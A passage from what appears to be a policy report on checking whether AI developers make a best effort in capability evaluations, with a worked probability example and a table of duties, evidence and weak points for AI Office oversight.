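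Excusing every miss would be a mistake, however, because a careless developer could always say that the better method came later. Repeated misses are stronger evidence of carelessness than a single miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that outsiders beat a careful developer's score by at least 10 points within six months in 30% of cases, and a careless developer's score in 80%. An official who initially sees a 10% chance that a developer is careless should raise that estimate to 23% after one such miss and to 85% after four in a row. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which they would not be if one new scaffold had raised the scores of all four models. The AI Office could estimate the real rates because it receives reports from many developers over several years.

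### Best effort as a set of duties

A promise of "best effort" is hard to check because it combines duties that need different evidence. The table separates them.

| Duty | Evidence | Who could check it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least the best published method that suits the test | A dated list of the methods considered, with reasons for rejecting any | The AI Office, with outside experts | Experts may disagree about which method is best |
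| Use any better method the company already has | Scaffolds and results from its own product teams | Embedded assessors, or staff who report concerns | Outsiders rarely know that the method exists |
| Match the assumed attacker | The attacker's staff, time, access and computing budget, next to those of the test | The AI Office | The developer chooses the attacker |
| Match normal use | Product documentation, next to the test's tools and scaffold | Anyone, for public products whose test set-up is published | The developer may not know how customers use the model |
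| Test the right version | Version numbers, training dates and a list of safeguards | Embedded assessors and the AI Office | A separate internal model may escape the full assessment |
| Deal with refusals and software faults | Counts of both, with samples that the AI Office has chosen | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | A developer could leave attempts off the list |
| Raise the budget until the score levels off or the test matches the attacker's budget | Scores at budgets at least ten times apart | Anyone who can see the curve | A poor scaffold also gives a flat curve |
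| Let outsiders try methods of their own | Their own account of their access, time and results | The AI Office | The developer chooses the outsiders |
| Retest when a better method appears | A dated log of new methods and retests | Researchers and the AI Office | Someone has to find and disclose the method |
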